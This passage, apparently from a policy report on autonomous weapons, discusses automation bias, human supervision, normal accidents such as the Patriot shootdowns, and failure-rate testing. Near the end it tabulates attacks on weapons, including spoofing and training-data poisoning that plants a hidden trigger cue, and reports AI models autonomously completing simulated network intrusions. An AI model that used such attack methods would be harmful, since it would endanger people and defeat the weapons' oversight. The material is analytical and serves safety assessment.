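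Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice gave 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, which better indicates how often a person would accept a machine's error. The cadets were also better at the task itself, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that military training caused it.

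They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make unjustified distrust far more common than blind trust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which people's first answer was already right and they had no reason to change it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so we would expect about 524 easier rounds with advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials, close to that total.

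Operators can cause deaths by distrusting a machine that is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Evidence from other fields suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. But experts can still show it when lives are at stake. After American Patriot air-defence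 batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, an Army investigation criticised the crews' culture of "trusting the system without question".

The aircraft experiments were easier than supervising a weapon in one important respect, because participants formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's output and were then asked to reconsider. A supervisor often sees the machine's classification first and has to notice, without a prompt, that something is wrong. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure failures to act when a system gives no prompt.

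That kind of failure is a lapse in vigilance, and long, uneventful watches make it more likely. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss noticeably more of them within the first half-hour. Reliable machines make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A supervisor whose weapon has been right 999 times in a row is likely to check the thousandth target less carefully.

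### When supervision is only nominal

Scharre compares some supervisors to an inattentive person at the wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic. The steering wheel works, but it gives only an illusion of control. A supervisor has real control only if all six steps together take less time than is available before harm occurs, even for a slow operator on a bad day.

Workload alone can make it impossible for an operator to correct a weapon's error in time. Suppose one person supervises ten drones, each proposing one target a minute. That leaves six seconds per target, with no time for anything else. If half the proposals arrive together, some targets get almost no attention.

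The American base-defence system C-RAM divides the work between machine and operator more sensibly. Its radars detect and track incoming rounds, and its software aims the gun and marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. In theory the system could do the whole job alone, but Scharre values the button because each attack needs separate authorisation, so a fault that causes one bad shot does not automatically cause more.

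C-RAM's design does not prove that its operators catch errors. Whether they do depends on how often they refuse a shot, how often those refusals are correct, and whether they have information the software lacks. An operator who sees only a symbol marked "rocket" on the same radar display is confirming the software's classification. Scharre himself warns that without training and a culture of active participation, the person is in the loop "in name only".

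Procedures can make human approval a formality even when operators are alert. According to early reports on Israel's Lavender system, people had only seconds to check each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the important factor was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders would accept. Training staff to resist automation bias will not help much if commanders order them to act on weak evidence from a machine.

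Faster targeting systems add to the pressure. Maven, an American system that combines sensor data and helps to identify targets, let a team of 20 perform about as well as a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and much of the work it saves is searching and sorting. But the smaller team has far fewer people who could notice that a target looks wrong.

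### What a weapon does when it loses contact

Supervision also ends when the communications link fails. Crews of today's supervised defences usually sit on the same ship or base as the weapon, are connected to it by cable, and can physically disable it. A remote operator depends on a radio link and on software at both ends. Scharre describes three sets of rules that designers can build into uncrewed vehicles for when that link fails.

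A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people approved before it lost contact, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle also attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force to protect itself. A "fail-deadly" vehicle may attack targets that nobody has approved, which makes it fully autonomous once it loses contact.

Even the fail-safe option carries some risk, because nobody can withdraw an approval after the link is lost. A truck that was parked in a field when an officer approved the attack may be beside a school when the weapon arrives. Designers can reduce this risk by making approvals expire after a few minutes, but the weapon will then abandon some attacks that would have been sound.

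Jamming cuts pilots off from their drones daily in Ukraine, where both armies rely on last-mile autonomy to finish an attack without the pilot. In Scharre's terms, this autonomy is fail-safe because the software pursues only the target a person chose.

Terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to hit what the operator selected, but it leaves no chance to correct the selection, because the software takes over when a person's view is best. Over Kosovo, the picture became clear 12 seconds before impact, and the officer diverted the weapon away from a church with three seconds left. With terminal guidance and a jammed link, the weapon would have flown on to the church.

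Russia's later V2U drones and the ones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no link to a pilot, so the time to corrective action was the rest of the flight. If their software could choose targets that nobody had individually selected, they were fail-deadly from launch.

Operators can sometimes keep control of a weapon despite jamming. Both armies also fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries video and commands where radio fails but adds weight and limits range. Scharre points out that jamming rarely cuts off all communication. Capable militaries can use jam-resistant radios, which have a short range and low capacity but can carry a still image of a target and a yes-or-no answer. An operator in a nearby vehicle might therefore keep approving attacks when live video can no longer reach a distant base. The hardest cases are places where communication is poor even without enemy interference,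 such as under water.

### Does human approval cost too much speed?

The main military objection to human approval is that it takes time, and the side that waits may lose. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the target moves. In ten seconds, a missile flying at 700 metres per second covers 7 kilometres, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres, and a person running at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres, while a parked radar stays in place.

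For missile defence the objection is strong, and the number of incoming rounds matters even more than speed. Ignoring air resistance, a mortar round fired at 45 degrees at a base 4 kilometres away is in the air for about 29 seconds. If detection and interception leave 15 seconds for approvals, and each approval takes three, one operator can approve five shots. Approving shots against a salvo of 20 would take a minute, so 15 rounds would get through even if nobody made a mistake. This is why many air-defence systems have a supervised mode.

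The argument is much weaker for slower targets. Scharre considers the case for using autonomous weapons against people questionable at best, because a few seconds for approval hardly matter against attackers on foot. He also notes that the operator only has to authorise the target, because homing missiles already guide themselves.

Recent American practice supports this reply. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, Maven brought information to senior commanders for a decision in minutes, rather than the hours or days it once took. Most of the time was saved before the final decision. If finding and checking a target takes five minutes, another ten seconds for approval adds about 3%. However, these reports describe the speed of the process and do not show that the approvals were careful.

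Some slow targets are visible only briefly. A mobile missile launcher may fire and hide again within minutes, and a radar may switch off before a distant headquarters replies. This is mostly a reason to give the decision to someone closer who can answer in seconds. The objection is strongest when both sides use machines. Scharre acknowledges that if an enemy sends a hundred drones that react faster than people, more kinds of fighting will start to resemble missile defence. He would then accept supervised weapons in more situations, as long as the operator can still stop them.

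### The human as fail-safe, and the lesson of chess

Scharre distinguishes three jobs people do when they use weapons. As essential operators, they make the weapon work, for example by steering it. As moral agents, they judge whether an attack is worth the harm it may do. As fail-safes, they step in when the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes. The officer over Kosovo did all three at once. A satellite-guided bomb needs no steering, but a crew that can watch the target and call off the bomb can still do the other two jobs. Scharre expects machines to take over much of the operator's work and thinks the other two jobs are far harder to automate.

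His best example of a fail-safe is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov had no better sensors than the system, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, which nobody had programmed the system to consider. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

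Scharre also drew on "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. Garry Kasparov founded it in 1998 after losing to the computer Deep Blue. In 2016 Scharre wrote that such teams played better than people or programs alone. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had learned by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Chess programs have improved a great deal since, and there is now little sign that a human partner makes the best of them stronger. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days over a single move, nearly all games end in draws.

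Scharre partly foresaw this. He wrote in a footnote that people already added nothing when they had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, and that this limit would probably lengthen until they added nothing however long they had. He compared the fast games with missile defence. Chess therefore now supports the other side on one point, which is that once a machine is much better at a well-defined task, a person who overrules it usually makes the result worse.

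But his case for a human fail-safe does not depend on centaur chess. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a player must always move, whereas a person approving attacks can veto one without choosing another. The weapon then fires only if machine and person agree, so even someone who is worse than the machine at recognising targets can prevent many mistakes.

The software of the hypothetical city weapon described under inherent hazard flags 95 real targets and 198 other objects. If the weapon attacks all of them, 32% of its attacks are correct. If an operator reviews them first, wrongly rejecting 20% of the real targets and wrongly approving 20% of the others, the weapon attacks 76 real targets and about 40 other objects. The share of correct attacks doubles to about 66%, even though the operator's error rates are much higher than the software's 5% and 2%. However, the operator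 also prevents attacks on 19 real targets.

The gain depends on the operator making different mistakes from the software. An operator who sees the same blurred image as the software, has two seconds to look and habitually presses "approve" might reject only 10% of the false targets. About 178 mistaken attacks would then remain, and even if the operator approved every real target, only 35% of the attacks would be correct.

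## System complexity

Complexity affects how often a weapon fails more than how much harm each failure does. Here, a system is complex when its parts can affect one another in many ways, including ways its designers did not plan.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. With 1,000 parts, there are about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can test them all. A weapon also interacts with its crew, other weapons and its surroundings.

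### How complexity causes failures

A small software fault can cause a weapon system to fail. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, was guarding the area but never fired. In a 1992 report quoted by The Register (2004), the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, blamed a rounding error. Patriot counted time in tenths of a second. Computers use binary numbers, which cannot represent one tenth exactly, so each tick was wrong by about a ten-millionth of a second. After about 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

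The same error did no harm in short runs. Patriot's designers expected crews to move the battery often and so to run it for only a few hours at a time. The error became deadly when the Army used the system in a way the designers had not planned for, and a test lasting one afternoon would not have revealed it.

The environment can also defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. After the 2011 earthquake, its reactors shut down correctly, and diesel generators replaced the lost grid power. But the earthquake also caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which flowed over the plant's 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. Having many generators protects well against a mechanical fault in one of them, but does little against a flood that can reach most of them.

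Complexity also hides failures from the people who have to correct them. UNIDIR describes feedback loops that operators cannot observe directly and may not know exist. On the Apollo 13 moon mission, the astronauts heard and felt an oxygen tank explode, but they and the ground controllers still needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings. Neural networks add to the problem because even their developers cannot easily tell why a network produces a given output.

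### Three Mile Island and Perrow's theory

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Scharre retells the accident from Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag for another system covered the control panel light that showed the valve was closed.

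The reactor overheated and shut itself down, but its core was still producing heat and the pressure kept rising. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as it should have, but then stuck open. All of this took 13 seconds. Over the following hours, about a third of the core's cooling water escaped through the open valve.

The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Scharre says that the indicator light for the relief valve had failed. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, however, the light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency water supply because they believed that the reactor had too much water. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

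Perrow's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its people and procedures. At Three Mile Island a seal leaked, a valve stuck, and someone left another valve closed. Each of these failures was minor.
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. The seal had no direct connection with the pumps, and the repair tag had nothing to do with the valve whose light it covered.
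3. Operators often cannot understand such a combination while it is happening. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators could not know which instruments to trust.
4. In a tightly coupled system, a fault spreads with little time or slack to interrupt it.
5. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore eventually have an accident that its designers did not prevent. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it results from the way the system is built, even if it is very rare.

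The conclusion applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely causes failures in others within minutes. Engineers understand fairly well how the parts of a dam interact, although the dam is tightly coupled. UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to have both properties, or to be part of larger systems that do.

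Perrow also doubts that better management can solve the problem. In his view, as summarised in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), central control makes an organisation less complex but couples its parts more tightly, while giving local staff more freedom does the opposite. Extra safeguards don't always help, because each adds parts that can fail or interact with the rest.

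### The Tornado shootdown

Scharre's main military example is the Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where objects are much easier to mistake for one another. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode.

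Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit the second of two British Tornado bombers returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. Scharre dates the shootdown to 24 March, but the official British inquiry (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004) and the American one (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004) both date it to 22 March, when it was already the early hours of 23 March in Kuwait.

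The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

An identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have prevented the mistake. The battery sends out a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF had lost power. The cockpit did not necessarily warn of such a failure, so the crew did not know to follow the procedures for a broken IFF. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

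The battery's operators still had to approve the shot. They had about a minute to decide while watching up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. Their communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, as the rules of engagement allowed. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

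Scharre describes the automated identification, the IFF and the human operator as independent safeguards that all failed, but the inquiry's findings suggest that they were not independent. The computer treated the missing IFF reply as evidence that the object was hostile, so the broken IFF also weakened the automated identification. The operators then saw the computer's conclusion as a symbol on their screen and had little else to check it against.

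### The F/A-18 shootdown

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Even in automatic mode, a battery could then fire only after someone brought a launcher to "ready". The order was meant to give people a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In Hawley's account, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the nearby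 F/A-18.

Keeping the launchers on standby did not cause this accident, because a battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready would have fired at the false track anyway. But the precaution only worked if the person ordering "ready" remembered that, in automatic mode, the order would let the battery fire on its own.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account from Hawley's. It concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain how anyone could mistake a plane's radar profile for that of a much faster missile.

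The two accounts may partly agree. Hawley says that the order to make the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire, which might explain why the official summary describes a launch order. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft can create a false missile track. If that happened, the false track came from the F/A-18 itself, but Postol presents this explanation as a guess. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

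In either version, agreement between the batteries was weak evidence that the missile was real, because batteries that run the same software and interfere with each other's radars can make the same mistake.

### Could anyone have foreseen the shootdowns?

Scharre considers both shootdowns normal accidents. The loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory well, because it resulted from a combination of a false track, a misunderstood order, an automatic firing mode and a seeker that found the wrong object. The loss of the Tornado fits less well, because several of the problems were well known. The Defense Science Board found that IFF had performed badly in many exercises. Patriot batteries had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. A member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

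Patriot seems to have suffered from both neglect and complexity. If so, the Army could have prevented the Tornado's loss by acting on warnings it already had, but there would still be other combinations that nobody had thought of, and the Army would also need to limit the damage they could do.

Investigators can easily underestimate complexity because they already know how the accident ended. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it thought there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on AI in warfare, similarly treats brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operator problems.

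Scharre argues that human control still limited the damage, because people could stop the batteries once they realised something was wrong. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept mistaking friendly aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. This case is hypothetical but plausible, because the criteria that matched one descending aircraft would also have matched others.

### How rare failures add up

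Patriot's error rate is very different when measured per engagement than per sortie. Its crews fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The rate per engagement matters more to a commander deciding whether a reported missile is real, while a pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly past a battery needs the rate per sortie.

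With about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, the Defense Science Board put the number of times that one could have observed a friendly aircraft in the millions. Even a tiny chance of failure on each occasion can then produce accidents. If every exposure has the same probability of failure p, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n exposures is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

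The chance that one exposure passes without a failure is 1 − p. Raising this to the power n gives the chance that all n exposures pass without a failure, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure. The expected number of failures is n × p. The table uses a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Exposures | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
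| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 300 | Almost 100% |

A system that works correctly 99.99% of the time would fail about 300 times in three million exposures. If Patriot had three million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, its two shootdowns imply an error rate of about 1 in 1.5 million. Although that rate would be impressive for most machines, the two shootdowns killed three people.

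### What a test without failures proves

The same formula shows how much testing a weapon needs. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The developer needs enough trials that a weapon with that failure rate or a higher one would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For p = 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n is 3 divided by p. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

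Even this result would not be reassuring for a weapon with millions of exposures, because a true failure rate just below 1 in 10,000 would still mean almost 300 failures in three million exposures. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1.5 million, the developer would need about 4.5 million trials without a failure. No military could run that many live trials of an air-defence missile, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation, and its reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is.

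The calculation also assumes that the trials represent real use. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, said in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A live test against one target missile in an empty sky cannot show how often a battery would mistake a returning bomber for a missile. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the test script.

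A software update can make earlier trials less informative. When DOT&E assessed a new version of Patriot's software in 2013, it found better performance against some threats and worse performance against others. So thirty thousand successful trials of the old version would not have established the new version's failure rate.

Failures are often not independent. Suppose a commander launches 100 weapons, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If their failures are independent, there is about a 1% chance that at least one fails and almost no chance that all of them do. If they share a software flaw triggered by a particular kind of weather, there may be a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 100 fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.01 in both cases, but the shared flaw makes a disaster involving all 100 weapons far more likely. Testing the weapons one at a time in ordinary weather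 would not reveal this flaw.

### Organisations that rarely have accidents

High-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, run complex and dangerous systems for decades with very few serious accidents. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, these organisations put safety first, train continuously, often with simulators, and encourage staff to look out for problems. They also avoid Perrow's dilemma about control by letting local staff make quick decisions while everyone works towards goals set at the top.

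The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is perhaps the strongest evidence against Perrow's pessimism. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. The programme focuses on keeping water out of the submarine and helping a flooded one resurface. For every part that matters to these two tasks, the Navy requires documentary proof of the material, workmanship and testing, which auditors check.

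Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now, but it has lost only one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Luck can hardly explain such a large difference. Submarines and training also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE may not account for the whole improvement, but the record shows that accidents can become extremely rare even in a complex system whose failures can kill everyone on board.

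SUBSAFE would be hard to copy for autonomous weapons. It protects against one main danger, which does not change as enemies adapt. A submarine's hull also changes slowly, while a weapon's software may change several times a year. High-reliability organisations depend on experienced people who notice small problems early, but nobody watches a fully autonomous weapon during its mission. Its designers, testers and maintenance crews could still work this way, but they would have to find problems before launch or after the mission.

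Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003, and Hawley thought in 2017 that they still did not. The Army saw Patriot's performance against Scuds in 1991 as a success, and afterwards it cut training and used less experienced crews. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a similar pattern, which they call practical drift, in other organisations. A good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually abandon written procedures for more convenient ones. The shortcuts do no visible harm until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together again.

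After the shootdowns, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, and instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications. The Air Force also barred the batteries from firing without its permission. This protects friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile may arrive before a battery gets permission to fire.

### Is normal accident theory testable?

Critics object that almost any evidence can be made to fit Perrow's theory. An accident in a complex system seems to confirm it, but if the system runs safely for 40 years, a defender can say that 40 years was too short or that the system was not so tightly coupled after all. Perrow provided no precise scale for complexity or coupling, so researchers can classify the same system differently. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues have also argued that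 he underestimated what engineers can do, since they can remove dangerous interactions and add slack as well as backups.

Even Three Mile Island may not be a good example. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water. They closed the valve in time, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins therefore argued that poor management explains the accident better than complexity does. Scharre's claim that the operators "simply could not have known better" may be fair to the people in the control room, but their industry had the relevant information.

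The claim that accidents are inevitable is also weaker than it sounds. In the formula above, the chance of at least one failure approaches 100% over time for any system with a constant failure probability above zero, whether it is a simple mine or a nuclear plant. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the objection that inevitability does not matter in practice if the expected time to an accident is much longer than the system's life. A weapon with a 1 in 10 million chance of failure per mission would have about a 0.01% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 missions.

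However, part of Perrow's argument still holds despite this objection. Showing that an accident is unlikely within a weapon's lifetime requires knowing the failure rate, which complexity makes hard to measure. For autonomous weapons, the theory is therefore more useful as a reason to distrust very low failure estimates than as a prediction that a particular weapon will fail.

### When a more sophisticated system fails less

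Simple weapons are not always safer than complex ones. An anti-personnel mine is entirely predictable. A mine that could distinguish a soldier from a child would need more sensors and software, and so have more ways to fail, but it might still kill fewer civilians.

The inquiry into the Tornado's loss also led to recommendations that would make systems more sophisticated. The Ministry of Defence's summary recommends a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, which would require more wiring and another indicator. The Defense Science Board wanted air-defence systems to share and compare their tracks, because a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Both changes would add connections, but they would also give people information that might have prevented the shootdown.

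More advanced technology can also create new kinds of failure. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", a problem with controllers that adjust their own settings. While a machine runs steadily, such a controller receives too little varied data to keep its settings accurate, and they slowly drift. After a long period of normal operation, the machine suddenly begins to swing back and forth. These swings give the controller enough data to correct its settings, and the machine becomes stable again. A simple thermostat cannot fail this way because it does not adjust its own settings.

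The value of an addition depends on whether it removes more failures than it creates and whether users can still tell what the system is doing. A warning light is useful if it shows the actual state of a valve, but the light at Three Mile Island showed something else and made things worse.

### Recent accidents at sea

Two accidents in US Navy tests off California in 2025 show how failures can combine in uncrewed vessels. Reuters reported in August that one drone boat had stalled during a test the month before, and that another then hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a different drone boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, and the support boat towing it capsized and threw its captain into the water. Another vessel rescued him. Reuters's source attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication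 between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

In another test that May, according to a Wall Street Journal report, more than a dozen drone boats rejected commands and automatically went idle as a safety measure, leaving them adrift in the way of other vessels. Stopping is often safest for a single machine on an empty range, but it can endanger others in a busy sea lane.

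These faults occurred in tests, which are partly meant to find them, and none of the boats attacked anything. The public accounts come largely from unnamed sources and leaked documents, but they do show that software from several suppliers can fail where the components connect. The number of trials is not public, so nobody outside the programme can calculate a failure rate.

The Navy has published much more about an accident on a crewed ship. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit its target, whose crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Navy investigators blamed rushed training, failed equipment and poor communication in a 152-page report, and called the incident entirely avoidable. The War Zone's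 *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the strike group had been in the Red Sea for only a week, and that Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked it with drones and cruise missiles.

The Gettysburg mistook returning aircraft for enemy missiles despite having a full crew and more than 20 years of lessons from Patriot to draw on. Its crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

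## Hacking and deception by adversaries

No enemy caused the Patriot shootdowns or the accident at Three Mile Island, and these failures surprised everyone. In war, an opponent can also spend years looking for ways to make a weapon fail. Scharre sees this as the crucial difference between military systems and power plants or airliners.

It also means that failure rates from peacetime tests do not carry over to war. A test shows how often a weapon meets a situation it cannot handle when nobody is arranging such situations. An enemy who finds one can create it on purpose, repeatedly, and at the worst moment, such as the first hour of an offensive. A simple formula shows the effect:

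failure rate in war = (1 − a) × p + a × s

Suppose a weapon fails in 1 in 10,000 test encounters. In combat, the enemy tries a trick in one encounter in ten, and the trick works 30% of the time. The weapon then fails in about 3% of encounters, 300 times the test rate. Reducing the test failure rate barely helps, because even a weapon that never failed in tests would still fail in 3% of encounters. Thirty thousand faultless trials would not show how often the trick works unless the testers happened to try the same trick. The enemy will also use it more often once it has worked.

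### Six kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it affects | What can result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A way into the software, through a radio link, a supplier or maintenance equipment | Commands, programs and stored target data | Shutdown, stolen data or hostile control |
| Jamming | A transmitter strong enough to drown out the real signal | Radio links, satellite navigation, radar | The weapon loses contact or no longer knows where it is |
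| Spoofing | A transmitter and knowledge of the signal to imitate | Navigation, identification and other sensors | The weapon accepts a false position or identity |
| Behavioural hacking | Knowledge of how the weapon responds, often just from watching it | No component, since everything works as designed | The weapon wastes ammunition or fires where the enemy wants |
| Manipulated inputs | Control over how an object looks, and sometimes a copy of the recognition model | The recognition model | A target goes unseen or gets the wrong label |
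| Poisoned training data | A way to add or alter training examples | The model, before anyone uses it | Normal performance until a chosen cue appears |

Each attack needs its own defence. Encryption can stop an enemy from forging commands, but it does not protect against a tank painted to confuse a camera. Attackers can also combine methods, for example by jamming a drone's link to its pilot and then spoofing its position.

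### Official findings on weapon cybersecurity

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its first broad review of weapon cybersecurity in October 2018. According to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018), the Pentagon's own tests routinely found vulnerabilities that threatened the missions of weapons under development. The Pentagon had only recently made the problem a priority, despite decades of warnings. The GAO also found that the weapons' complexity made the vulnerabilities worse, as Defense Daily's *GAO Warns Of Cyber Security Vulnerabilities In Weapon Systems* reported.

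In one test, a two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Programme officials told the auditors they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. The auditors did not name the weapons, and the manufacturers may have fixed many of the flaws before delivery. But the testers probably missed other flaws, because the tests were limited in time and scope.

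The next review, GAO (2021), found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing but had awarded some weapon contracts without cybersecurity requirements and added only vague ones later. A contractor only has to deliver what the contract specifies, so a late or vague requirement may change little.

In June 2026 GAO warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The warning concerns testing in general, but it matters for cybersecurity because the 2018 review relied on operational tests to find the flaws. A weapon that skips such tests may reach troops with flaws that an enemy could find first.

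### AI models as attackers

Breaking into a well-protected system used to require scarce experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how much of this work AI models can do alone.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

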